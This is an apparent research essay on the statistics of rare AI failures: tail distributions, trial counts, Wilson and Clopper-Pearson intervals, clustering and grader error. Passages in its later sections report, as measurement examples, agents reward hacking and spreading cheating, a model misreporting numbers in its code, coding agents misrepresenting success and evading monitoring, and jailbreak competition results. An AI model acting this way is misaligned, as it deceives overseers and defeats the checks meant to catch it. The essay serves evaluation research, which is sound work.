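If the true tail is exponential, 359,000 trials would probably find a failure beyond six standard deviations. An evaluator who assumes a Gaussian would expect to need three billion, and may wrongly conclude that looking for such failures is impractical, or that they are too rare to be worth looking for. Developers already work at the scale of 359,000 trials. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's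 GPT-5-series models.

Finance has a well-known case of the second mistake. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described the bank's losses as "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often a Gaussian would produce such losses. A loss of four standard deviations should occur on one trading day in 31,560, or once in 126 years, a loss of six about once in four million years, and a loss of 25 about once in 10¹³⁵ years. *Theory of Financial Risk* says that a Gaussian fluctuation of even ten standard deviations "never happens", and that the price changes of most financial assets are not Gaussian. With the Gaussian-Laplace distribution in the table, a four-standard-deviation loss would occur about once in nine years and a six-standard-deviation loss about once in 480 years.

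An exponential tail does not explain Goldman's losses either, because even a pure Laplace distribution would produce a 25-standard-deviation day only once in about 18 trillion years. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common power-law model of price changes, would produce one about every 300 years when scaled to the same standard deviation. Dowd and colleagues argue in a footnote that allowing for fat tails makes no practical difference to such tiny probabilities, which is true of exponential tails but not of power laws. Goldman may also have underestimated its standard deviation.

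Across all thresholds, a heavier tail does put testers at a disadvantage, because it widens the range of thresholds that a test will probably not reach but deployment probably will. For a test of 10,000 trials followed by a billion uses, this range is 3.8 to 6.1 standard deviations under the Gaussian and 4.9 to 10.7 under the Gaussian-Laplace distribution. The range widens because the heavier tail raises the worst scores in deployment by much more than it raises the highest scores in the test.

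It is therefore cautious to assume the heavier tail when estimating harm in deployment, but the lighter tail when choosing the size of a test. An evaluator who runs the 6,570 trials suggested by the Gaussian-Laplace model will have only a 19% chance of seeing a score above four standard deviations if the distribution is actually Gaussian.

### Ten thousand trials with no score above four

In the running example, the worst of the 10,000 outputs scored 60, so the company saw no score more than four standard deviations above the mean. The probability of that result is

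(1 − 0.0000317)^10,000 ≈ 73% under the Gaussian, and

(1 − 0.000456)^10,000 ≈ 1% under the Gaussian-Laplace distribution.

The expected number of scores above 60 is 0.3 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. If the company had assumed a Gaussian, seeing no scores above 60 would have taught it little, because it would have expected none. The same result would have surprised the company if it had assumed equal shares of Gaussian and Laplace variance, and would have given it reason to doubt that assumption.

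These percentages are probabilities of the result under each model, not probabilities that the models are correct. To calculate the second from the first, the company also needs to know how plausible it found each model before seeing the result. If it considered only these two models and thought them equally likely, it should now be about 99% confident in the Gaussian, because the result was 70 times as probable under that model.

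A single extreme score would be far stronger evidence against the Gaussian. The chance of at least one score above 80 in 10,000 trials is about one in 100,000 under the Gaussian and 8% under the Gaussian-Laplace distribution. An evaluator who was 99.9% sure of the Gaussian should be only 11% sure after seeing such a score. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies this reasoning to partners in an investment firm who called a loss a "10 sigma" event to excuse themselves. Such a loss is so improbable under a Gaussian that even a prior doubt of one in ten billion is enough to reject the Gaussian in favour of a thick-tailed alternative.

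### How the answer depends on the Laplace share

The comparison so far has used a Laplace share w of 0.5. At this share, the crossover point, where the exponential component begins to dominate the tail, is at one standard deviation. The next table varies w and keeps the total variance at 1.

| Laplace share w | Crossover point | Trials to see a score above 4 | Trials to see a score above 6 | Chance of none above 4 in 10,000 |
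|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 94,600 | 3.04 billion | 73% |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 69,700 | 336 million | 65% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 34,900 | 19.1 million | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6,570 | 359,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 1,710 | 29,000 | 0.000003% |

(The trial counts again give a 95% chance of at least one such score.)

With a share of 0.1, a threshold of four standard deviations lies almost exactly at the crossover, where the exponential component has barely begun to dominate, and the trial count is only 26% below the Gaussian one. At six standard deviations, it is lower than the Gaussian count by a factor of nine. With a share of 0.5, a threshold of four standard deviations is already well past the crossover, and the trial count is lower by a factor of 14.

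The scale b of the exponential component also changes with the share. Well past the crossover, one more standard deviation multiplies the trial count by exp(1/b), which is about 88 for a share of 0.1, 24 for 0.2, 7.4 for 0.5 and 4.1 for a pure Laplace distribution. So even though a small Laplace component has an exponential tail, very severe failures can still take too many trials to find by direct testing.

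The last column matters most for the company. A test with no scores above 60 is good evidence against a share of 0.5 and overwhelming evidence against a pure Laplace distribution. But like the count of scores above 50, it can't show whether the share is 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so the company can't use this result to decide how large the next test should be.

### Trial counts from a measured tail

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated exceedance probabilities for a severity score on commercial models. The score was the length of the response in tokens, and a response counted as a failure if it ran past a set length, which wastes computing power. They first found the length that the longest tenth of responses reached. They then generated more prompts similar to the ones that produced those responses, found the length that the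 longest tenth of the new responses reached, and repeated the process. Each step divides the probability by ten. The first two columns below come from 3,700 evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at its high reasoning setting. The third comes from the detection formula.

| Response length (tokens) | Estimated probability of reaching it | Trials for a 95% chance of one |
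|---|---|---|
| 878 | 10% | 29 |
| 1,719 | 1% | 299 |
| 8,118 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 20,000 | 0.034% | 8,940 |

Each tenfold fall in probability adds the same number of tokens in an exponential tail, and fewer each time in a Gaussian tail. In these data, the fall from 10% to 1% added 841 tokens and the next tenfold fall added about 6,400. The tail is therefore much heavier than exponential over this range, and neither the Gaussian nor the Gaussian-Laplace distribution fits it. Extending an exponential curve from the first two rows would put the chance of a 20,000-token response below one in 10²³, but 8,940 trials would probably contain one.

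This is a single run for one model and one kind of failure, and the prompts were not typical of real use. Eshra and colleagues built them by drawing random points from a Gaussian distribution and converting each to a string of tokens using a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. In their tests on other models, changing the small model that supplied the prompts changed the probabilities by up to a factor of about a hundred. They warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

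### Seeing one failure and estimating the rate

One failure shows that the failure is possible, but it says little about how often it happens. Dividing the standard error of the observed rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), by p gives the relative error r, and solving for n gives

n = (1 − p)/(p r²) ≈ 1/(p r²).

Beck and Zuev derive the same expression. Since the expected number of failures is np, the evaluator needs about 1/r² failures for a relative error of r, or four for 50%, 25 for 20% and 100 for 10%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that fails once in 100,000 trials. Measuring that rate with a standard error of one in a million, a relative error of 10%, takes ten million trials. Seeing at least one failure with 95% confidence takes about 300,000.

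When p is small, estimating it with a 10% relative error takes about 33 times as many trials as having a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Both numbers are proportional to 1/p, so the tail shape changes them by the same factor. For scores above four standard deviations, estimating the rate to 10% takes 3.2 million trials under the Gaussian and 219,000 under the Gaussian-Laplace distribution with equal shares. Above six, it takes 101 billion under the Gaussian and 12 million under the Gaussian-Laplace.

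A relative error of 10% is still fairly loose, because the true rate will often lie more than one standard error from the estimate. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, sets a stricter standard. If 1% of animals have a bad outcome, 29,799 animals must be sampled for the 95% upper limit on the rate to average no more than 1.1%. A standard error of 10% would take 9,900 animals, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad outcome would take 299. Most of the difference between 9,900 and 29,799 is because a one-sided 95% limit lies about 1.64 standard errors above the estimate, and the number of trials needed grows with the square of that multiple.

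Some tests need more than one sighting of a failure but not a precise estimate of its rate. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in a newly deployed model. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if the sample contained at least ten examples of it, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, with at most a 0.5% chance of missing each one. To be that sure of getting ten examples, the sample must contain 20 on average. With about 700,000 sampled items, the lowest rate they could count on detecting was therefore 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. If one example had been enough, the same sample would have covered rates down to one in 234,000 at 95% confidence. They also describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations and is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is 9.5% according to the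 formula, and a 95% chance would require 30 million conversations.

Comparing two rare rates is even harder. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write code that compares two secret tokens more securely, and wanted to know whether it now wrote the insecure version less often. Two thousand runs of each model typically produced no failures, so they could not tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. The 95% intervals for the two models stopped overlapping only after a few hundred thousand runs in total. Importance sampling, which draws trials from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the change, can greatly reduce the number of runs needed.

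## When does a Gaussian confidence interval understate a measured failure rate?

When failures are few, the usual Gaussian interval tends to put the failure rate too low, whatever the shape of the severity tail.

### The Wald interval after zero failures

Statisticians call the usual Gaussian interval for a proportion the Wald interval. For k failures in n trials, the observed rate is p̂ = k/n and the 95% interval is

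p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

A Gaussian interval uses the observed failure rate both as its centre and to calculate its margin of error. If there are no failures, both the centre and the margin are zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether there were ten trials or ten million, as though the evaluator had proved that the model never fails.

The coverage of an interval is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.001 and each test has 1,000 trials, so a test produces one failure on average. In 36.8% of tests no failures appear, and the 95% Wald interval is then the single point zero, which is below the true rate. With one to five failures, the interval contains the true rate. Six or more failures put the interval wholly above it, but occur in only 0.06% of tests. The coverage is therefore about 63%, and nearly all the misses understate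 the rate.

### Intervals that work with few failures

The Wilson interval corrects the margin of error. For each candidate rate p, it uses the standard error that the test would have if p were the true rate, and it keeps every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

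After zero failures the lower end is 0 and the upper end is z²/(n + z²). For 1,000 trials that is 3.84/1,003.84, or 0.383%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would. After zero failures in 1,000 trials, the upper end solves (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.025, which gives 0.368%. After one failure it solves

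(1 − p)^1,000 + 1,000p(1 − p)^999 = 0.025,

which gives 0.556%. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, at the price of intervals that are often wider than necessary.

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The Beta-Bernoulli method usually starts with a uniform prior, in which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and its middle 95% is a credible interval. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that interval.

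Often the evaluator needs only an upper limit. After zero failures, solving the detection formula for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. The company's limit of 3 in 10,000 on the chance of a score above 80 is an example. After one failure, the limit is about 4.7/n, the rate at which one failure or none would occur 5% of the time.

| Method | 0 failures in 1,000 | 1 failure in 1,000 |
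|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.096% to 0.296% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.383% | 0.018% to 0.564% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.368% | 0.003% to 0.556% |
| Beta-Bernoulli, uniform prior | 0.003% to 0.368% | 0.024% to 0.555% |
| One-sided 95% upper limit | at most 0.30% | at most 0.47% |

The one-sided limits are lower because the whole 5% chance of error is above the interval, while the two-sided limits have 2.5% on each side.

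After one failure, the Wald interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is little more than half as high as those of the other three intervals. Those three have nearly the same upper end but differ at the lower end. After zero failures, the Beta-Bernoulli interval starts at 0.0025%, or about one in 39,500, because it cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the distribution. If the model fails once in 100,000 trials, this interval lies entirely above the true rate in every 1,000-trial test, which errs on the side of caution. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting only an upper limit, or by using the shortest interval that holds 95% of the distribution. After zero failures, the shortest interval runs from 0 to 0.30%, the same as the rule of three.

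### How many failures a Gaussian interval needs

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends Gaussian intervals for language model benchmarks. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger unseen population. The central limit theorem then gives a standard error for the average score, if the scores have finite variance and there are many questions. He considers bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, unnecessary in ordinary cases. In his invented example, a model scores 65.5% on the 5,000 questions of the MATH benchmark, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The model gets about 1,725 questions wrong, which is enough for the Gaussian (Wald) interval to be very accurate.

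Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept Gaussian confidence intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue against them for those with fewer than a few hundred. In each experiment, they drew 100 true values and simulated 200 datasets per value for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For the simplest case, independent pass/fail questions, they drew the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Gaussian intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

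About two points of that two-and-a-half-point shortfall come from zero-width intervals. When the true accuracy is uniform, every score from 0 to 100 correct answers is equally likely, so about 2% of the datasets consist entirely of passes or entirely of failures. Their intervals have zero width and always miss the true accuracy. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly, and they too have zero width after a test with no failures, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide in practice.

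Their simulation covers ordinary accuracy scores and wasn't designed to test rare failures. Only about 1% of its true values lie below 0.01, the level at which 100 questions produce one success on average. For rare failures, whether the Gaussian formula works depends mostly on the expected number of failures, np, rather than the total number of trials. The Wald interval covers the true rate 94.3% of the time with 100 trials and a true rate of 50%, but again only 63% of the time with a million trials and a true rate of one in a million. The next table uses the Poisson approximation to the binomial, which is accurate for rare failures in a large test.

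| Expected failures | Wald coverage | Wald interval wholly below the true rate | Wilson coverage | Clopper-Pearson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 19.9% | 96.6% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 6.7% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 3.7% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

A 95% interval that misses equally often on each side would fall entirely below the true rate 2.5% of the time. The Wald interval does so more than twice as often when ten failures are expected, and still somewhat too often when a hundred are expected.

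Wilson coverage also falls slightly below the nominal level in the first two rows, so an evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage should use Clopper-Pearson. In the running example, with 14 failures in 10,000 trials, the choice of interval matters much less. The Wald interval runs from 0.07% to 0.21% and the Wilson interval from 0.08% to 0.23%.

### Intervals for average severity

When the company averages severity scores instead of counting failures, the shape of the score distribution has only a small effect on the interval. The standard second-order correction to the central limit theorem estimates that effect from the scores' skewness and excess kurtosis.

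With 100 trials, the usual 95% interval for the mean covers the true mean about 94.7% of the time if the scores are Gaussian. It falls slightly short of 95% because the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation. Coverage is also 94.7% for a Gaussian-Laplace distribution whose two components contribute equal variance, and 94.6% for an exponentially modified Gaussian with the same split. Even for purely exponential scores, coverage is 93.8% with 100 trials and 94.9% with 1,000.

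In the purely exponential case with 100 trials, the interval lies entirely below the true mean about 4.8% of the time and entirely above it about 1.4% of the time. A sample that by chance contains few high scores has both a low average and a low standard deviation, so its interval is too low and too narrow. The Wald interval fails for the same reason, but much more severely.

A very rare, very large loss can make the interval for the mean fail almost as badly. Suppose one output in 10,000 adds 10,000 points to its usual score, for example because it causes an expensive accident. These outputs raise the company's true mean from 20 to 21. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 trials contain none of them, and most of the intervals from those samples lie wholly below 21. The central limit theorem still holds because the variance is finite, but 1,000 trials are far too few for the Gaussian approximation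 to be accurate.

The interval for the mean does not limit single outputs, and more trials make it narrower while giving extreme scores more chances to appear. In the running example with equal Gaussian and Laplace shares, going from 10,000 trials to a million shrinks the margin of error for the mean from 0.2 points to 0.02, while the median worst score rises from about 69 to about 92. A range for single outputs has to use the standard deviation without dividing it by √n. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations runs from 0.4 to 39.6 and holds about 95% of outputs, but the severe failures are among the other 5%.

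### Repeated and related trials

All the intervals so far assume independent trials. Many evaluations break that assumption by asking several questions about one passage, translating one problem into several languages or running one prompt many times. Trials in such a group, or cluster, tend to pass or fail together. If every cluster has m trials and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the independent formula implies by a factor of

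1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Miller uses clustered standard errors, which estimate this effect from the data by adding up the products of deviations within each cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

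Clustering can matter even more for rare failures. Suppose the company ran 100 prompts 100 times each, and all 14 failures came from one prompt. The clustered standard error is 0.14 percentage points, nearly four times the 0.037 that the independent formula gives. The corrected interval still relies on a Gaussian approximation, even though only one cluster contains any failures. If there were no failures, the clustered standard error would be zero, like the Wald standard error.

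The rule of three also depends on what the evaluator counts as a trial. If 10,000 independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit is 0.03%. If the 10,000 trials are instead 100 prompts run 100 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does, the evaluator has effectively tested only 100 cases and the limit is 3%. The right limit lies between these two and depends on how much failure probabilities vary between prompts, which the evaluator can't estimate from a test with no failures.

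Bowyer and colleagues also simulated small clustered benchmarks. Gaussian intervals adjusted for clustering still had too little coverage, and only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, which it recommends even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The models use partial pooling, so the estimate for each group of questions also uses data from the other groups. This works well when the groups are similar. With very few failures, though, the data provide little information about how much the groups differ, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

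Agents that work together also form clusters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A single early cheat can change the whole network's result, so it is safer to analyse each network as one unit than to treat its 256 agents as independent trials, which would make the interval far too narrow.

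### The tested prompts and the wider population

An evaluator may want to know how often a model fails on the prompts in the test, or how often it would fail on all prompts of that kind. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the corresponding success rates benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and argue that the two need different confidence intervals.

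The difference comes from two sources of variance. If an evaluator runs n prompts K times each, the variance of the average is

V_between/n + V_within/(nK),

where V_between measures how much failure probabilities differ from prompt to prompt, and V_within is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. An interval for the wider population needs both terms. An interval for the tested prompts needs only the second, since the prompts are fixed.

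In the earlier example, 1% of prompts fail on a tenth of their runs and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 0.1%. With 100 prompts run 100 times each, the typical standard error for the failure rate on those prompts is 0.03 percentage points. For the failure rate in the wider population, it is 0.10 points, as large as the rate being measured. Running 10,000 different prompts once each would reduce the population standard error to 0.03 points with the same total number of runs. Miller recommends rerunning questions to reduce V_within, but rerunning does not reduce the variance between prompts.

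If a model always gives the same output to the same prompt, running each prompt once measures the benchmark failure rate exactly. If no run fails, an interval from 0% to 0% is correct for the tested prompts, but it would be wrong for any larger population.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, compares methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. The simple Gaussian interval was too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, often gave a narrower interval for generalized accuracy. These regressions usually assume that question difficulties follow a Gaussian distribution on a log-odds scale. That assumption is reasonable for a benchmark with many right and wrong answers, but a handful of failures is too few to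 confirm that it holds for the rare prompts that cause them.

The two kinds of variance also matter in practice. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that two agents can have the same accuracy when one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks on each run. Developers can find and fix the first agent's failures much more easily. The comment recommends running each task several times and reporting how severe the failures are as well as how often they occur.

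### Errors by the grader

None of these intervals allows for mistakes in scoring. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 trials and a second model grades its outputs. The grader catches 90% of real failures, a proportion called its sensitivity, and wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, its false-positive rate. A million trials would produce roughly these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
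| Real failures | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs | 1,000 | 998,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are real failures. The 95% interval for the flag rate runs from 0.103% to 0.115%, but the true failure rate is 0.01%. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals would be almost the same, because 1,090 flags are enough for the Gaussian approximation. More trials would narrow the interval but not move it closer to the true rate.

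If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, a simple formula corrects the estimate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

With the numbers above, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.01%. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate changes the result a lot. If an evaluator took the false-positive rate to be 0.9 per 1,000, the estimated failure rate would be 0.021%, about twice the true value. At 1.1 per 1,000, the estimate would be negative.

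Checking all 1,090 flags by hand is more reliable and removes the false positives, but it leaves out the ten failures that the grader missed. The estimate is then 90 per million, with a Wilson interval from 73 to 111 that still contains the true rate of 100. With ten million trials, the interval would run from about 84 to 96 and fall entirely below the true rate. The missed failures are hard to measure because only about one in 100,000 unflagged outputs is a failure. If a reviewer read 3,000 unflagged outputs and found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate among unflagged outputs, which is ten times the true overall rate.

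Hand checks need care too, since a reviewer who expects mostly false positives may dismiss real failures. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt an agent to cheat. The cheating rate was close to zero on almost every task, and the few flagged runs at first looked like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers used in its own code, so the flags were right.

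A test can also make cheating easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable ways to cheat into coding tasks, so that a program, rather than a human or a language model, can identify agents that use them. This largely removes grading error for the planted cheats, but an agent may also find others.

### Intervals for failure rates published in 2026

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2%. Each rate corresponds to roughly 170 sessions, enough that the Wald and Wilson intervals both run from about 1.7% to 2.3%. If the grader wrongly flagged one session in 1,000, false positives would make up only about a twentieth of the cases. Both intervals assume that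 sessions are independent, which may not be true if some developers or projects contributed many of them.

Even a much larger sample can produce an interval that is too narrow. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, reports a November 2026 competition in which 4,508 people tried to make AI models break their rules. They succeeded 157,308 times in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.013 percentage points. But only 1,179 participants had any success. Treating each person as a cluster would raise the margin tenfold, to about 0.14 points, even if every participant made the same number of attempts and the successful ones all succeeded equally often. Any differences in skill among the successful participants would widen it further.

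The tracker's lowest reward-hacking rates come from far less data. Gray Swan scores OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Each model therefore has at least 125 runs, and 0.8% of 125 is one run. The total is probably higher, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, which isn't a possible average for 25 scenarios with five runs each.

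For one failure in 125 independent runs, the Wald interval is −0.8% to 2.4% and the Wilson interval is 0.1% to 4.4%. For eight failures in 1,000 runs, the Wilson interval would be 0.4% to 1.6%. The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which Faisal reports as 1.2% to 7.8%, is a better guide to the precision because it reflects the test's design. It is about as wide as a Wald interval from 140 independent runs.

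A score of 0.8% could also mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. More runs of the same scenarios would then measure that 20% more precisely but add little information about how many other situations lead the model to cheat. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of situations, cheating in one of them would give a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.1% to 20% for the share of situations in which the model cheats.

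## Can an evaluation sample show what shape its tail has?

Using the formulas for the Gaussian-Laplace distribution requires knowing σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian part, and b, the scale of the Laplace part. The company in the running example must estimate both from only 10,000 scores. Since b determines how fast the tail decays, any error in estimating it causes an error in the forecast for scores above 80.

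### Fitting the model

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values under which the observed scores are most probable. The density has an exact formula, so a computer can sum its logarithm over all the scores and search for the values that make the sum largest. Reed notes that one can solve for μ algebraically, so the computer only has to search over σ and the decay rates of the two tails. Economists use the same method for the one-sided model. *Goodness-of-fit tests for stochastic frontier models based on the characteristic function* (2022) states that in large samples the estimates converge on the true values, with the smallest error that any standard method can achieve.

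The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm reaches the same answer by treating the split of each score into its two parts as missing data. In the one-sided case, it starts with guesses for μ, σ and b. It then calculates the expected size of each score's exponential part, which follows a truncated Gaussian distribution once the score is known. The average of these expected sizes becomes the new b, the average of the remainders becomes the new μ, and the expected spread of the remainders gives the new σ. The algorithm repeats these steps until the values stop changing.

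The method of moments estimates parameters without a numerical search. In the symmetric model, the excess kurtosis is 3w², where w is the Laplace share of the variance, so an evaluator can estimate w as √(k/3), where k is the sample excess kurtosis. If k is negative, the equation has no real solution, and if k is above 3, the estimated variance of the Gaussian part is negative. Reed warns that moment estimates for his generalized version of the distribution can also violate the requirement that σ² and the decay rates be positive.

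### When the fit finds no exponential part

Maximum likelihood never gives a negative variance, but it can give a b of exactly zero. Economists call this the "wrong skewness" problem in stochastic frontier analysis, where the one-sided part of the error represents firms' inefficiency. Inefficiency should skew the errors in one direction, but in some samples they skew the other way by chance, and the estimated inefficiency is then zero for every firm.

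Simar and Wilson (2005), in *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models*, measured how often samples are skewed in the wrong direction even when the model is correct. Their one-sided part was half-normal (the absolute value of a Gaussian variable). When that part supplied 27% of the total variance, almost a third of samples of 100 observations had the wrong skewness, as did about 3.5% of samples of 1,000. When it supplied 3.5% of the variance, about 20% of samples of 100,000 still did.

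Horrace and Wright (2016), in *Stationary Points for Parametric Stochastic Frontier Models*, found the same pattern in simulations with an exponential one-sided part, though they could not prove the link to skewness. Expanding the likelihood for small b shows where it comes from. Adding a small exponential part to the best-fitting Gaussian changes the log-likelihood of n scores by about

n g b³ / (3s³),

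where s is the sample standard deviation and g is the sample skewness. If g is negative, every small positive b makes the fit worse, so the search settles at zero. With an exponential share of 10%, this happens in about 40% of samples of 100 and 21% of samples of 1,000.

In the symmetric model the corresponding change is n k b⁴ / (2s⁴), so a negative sample kurtosis has the same effect. If the company's true Laplace share were 0.1, about 29% of samples of 10,000 would have negative excess kurtosis. For those samples the fitted model would be a plain Gaussian, and the company would estimate the chance of a score above 80 as one in a billion when the true chance was one in 112 million.

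Researchers have often taken a zero estimate as a sign that the model is wrong. Simar and Wilson quote a software manual that gives this advice, and they knew of no published paper that reported a zero. They recommend collecting more data instead, because discarding the samples that give a zero biases the ones that remain. *Mixed Frequency Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) lists newer remedies that change the assumed distribution of inefficiency or how it is estimated. Horrace and Wright doubt that a different distribution helps when the one-sided part is very small, because all the usual candidates are then nearly the same model.

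### How many trials it takes to detect a Laplace part

For Gaussian data, the sample excess kurtosis has a standard error of about √(24/n). A 5% significance test therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a true excess kurtosis of 3w² when

n ≈ 24 (1.96 + 0.84)² / (3w²)² ≈ 21/w⁴.

Halving the share multiplies the required sample by 16. In the one-sided model the evaluator can test for skewness, which is easier to detect.

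| Share of variance | Excess kurtosis, Gaussian-Laplace | Trials to detect it | Skewness, exponentially modified Gaussian | Trials to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 330 | 0.71 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 13,000 | 0.18 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 210,000 | 0.06 | 12,000 |

The numbers in the first row are too low because the sample kurtosis varies more when the data have a heavy tail. Allowing for this raises 330 to about 760 but makes little difference at a share of 0.1.

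With 10,000 trials, the company has about a 65% chance of detecting a share of 0.2 and a 10% chance of detecting 0.1. Even if the test succeeds, the forecast remains very uncertain. Suppose the sample excess kurtosis is 0.12, which gives an estimated share of 0.2. The 95% interval for the kurtosis runs from about 0 to 0.24, so the share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.28. Across that range, the chance of a score above 80 rises from one in a billion to one in 1.4 million.

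Maximum likelihood does little better when the share is small, because the likelihood then depends on the data mainly through the same sample kurtosis, as the expansion shows. The company could estimate b more precisely by trusting the model completely, but most of its information about b would come from ordinary scores near the centre, which are evidence about the tail only if the model is right.

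### Fitting only the worst scores

The alternative is to discard the centre. In the peaks-over-threshold method, an analyst sets a high threshold u and fits a curve to the overshoots, the amounts by which scores exceed it. Hydrologists use this method to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from shorter records. It rests on a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan: for nearly all the continuous distributions in common use, the overshoots approach a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises. Under that distribution the chance that an overshoot is larger than y is

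(1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s is a scale and ξ is the tail index. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at a maximum overshoot of −s/ξ. As ξ approaches zero the formula becomes exp(−y/s), an exponential tail.

The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of scores above the threshold. The company has fourteen scores above 50, so if it estimated ξ as zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.5. We can keep the average overshoot at 3.5 points and see what each value implies for scores above 80:

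| Tail index | Chance of a score above 80 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | none (the tail ends at 60.5) |
| 0 | 1 in 3.8 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 65,000 |

To narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.1, the company would need about 384 failures, or 274,000 trials at the observed failure rate.

### Two different tails with the same index

Knowing ξ exactly would not let the company distinguish a Gaussian tail from a Gaussian-Laplace one, because both have a tail index of zero. The Gaussian tail bends downward on a log scale, but over the short range that a few overshoots cover, it looks straighter as the threshold rises.

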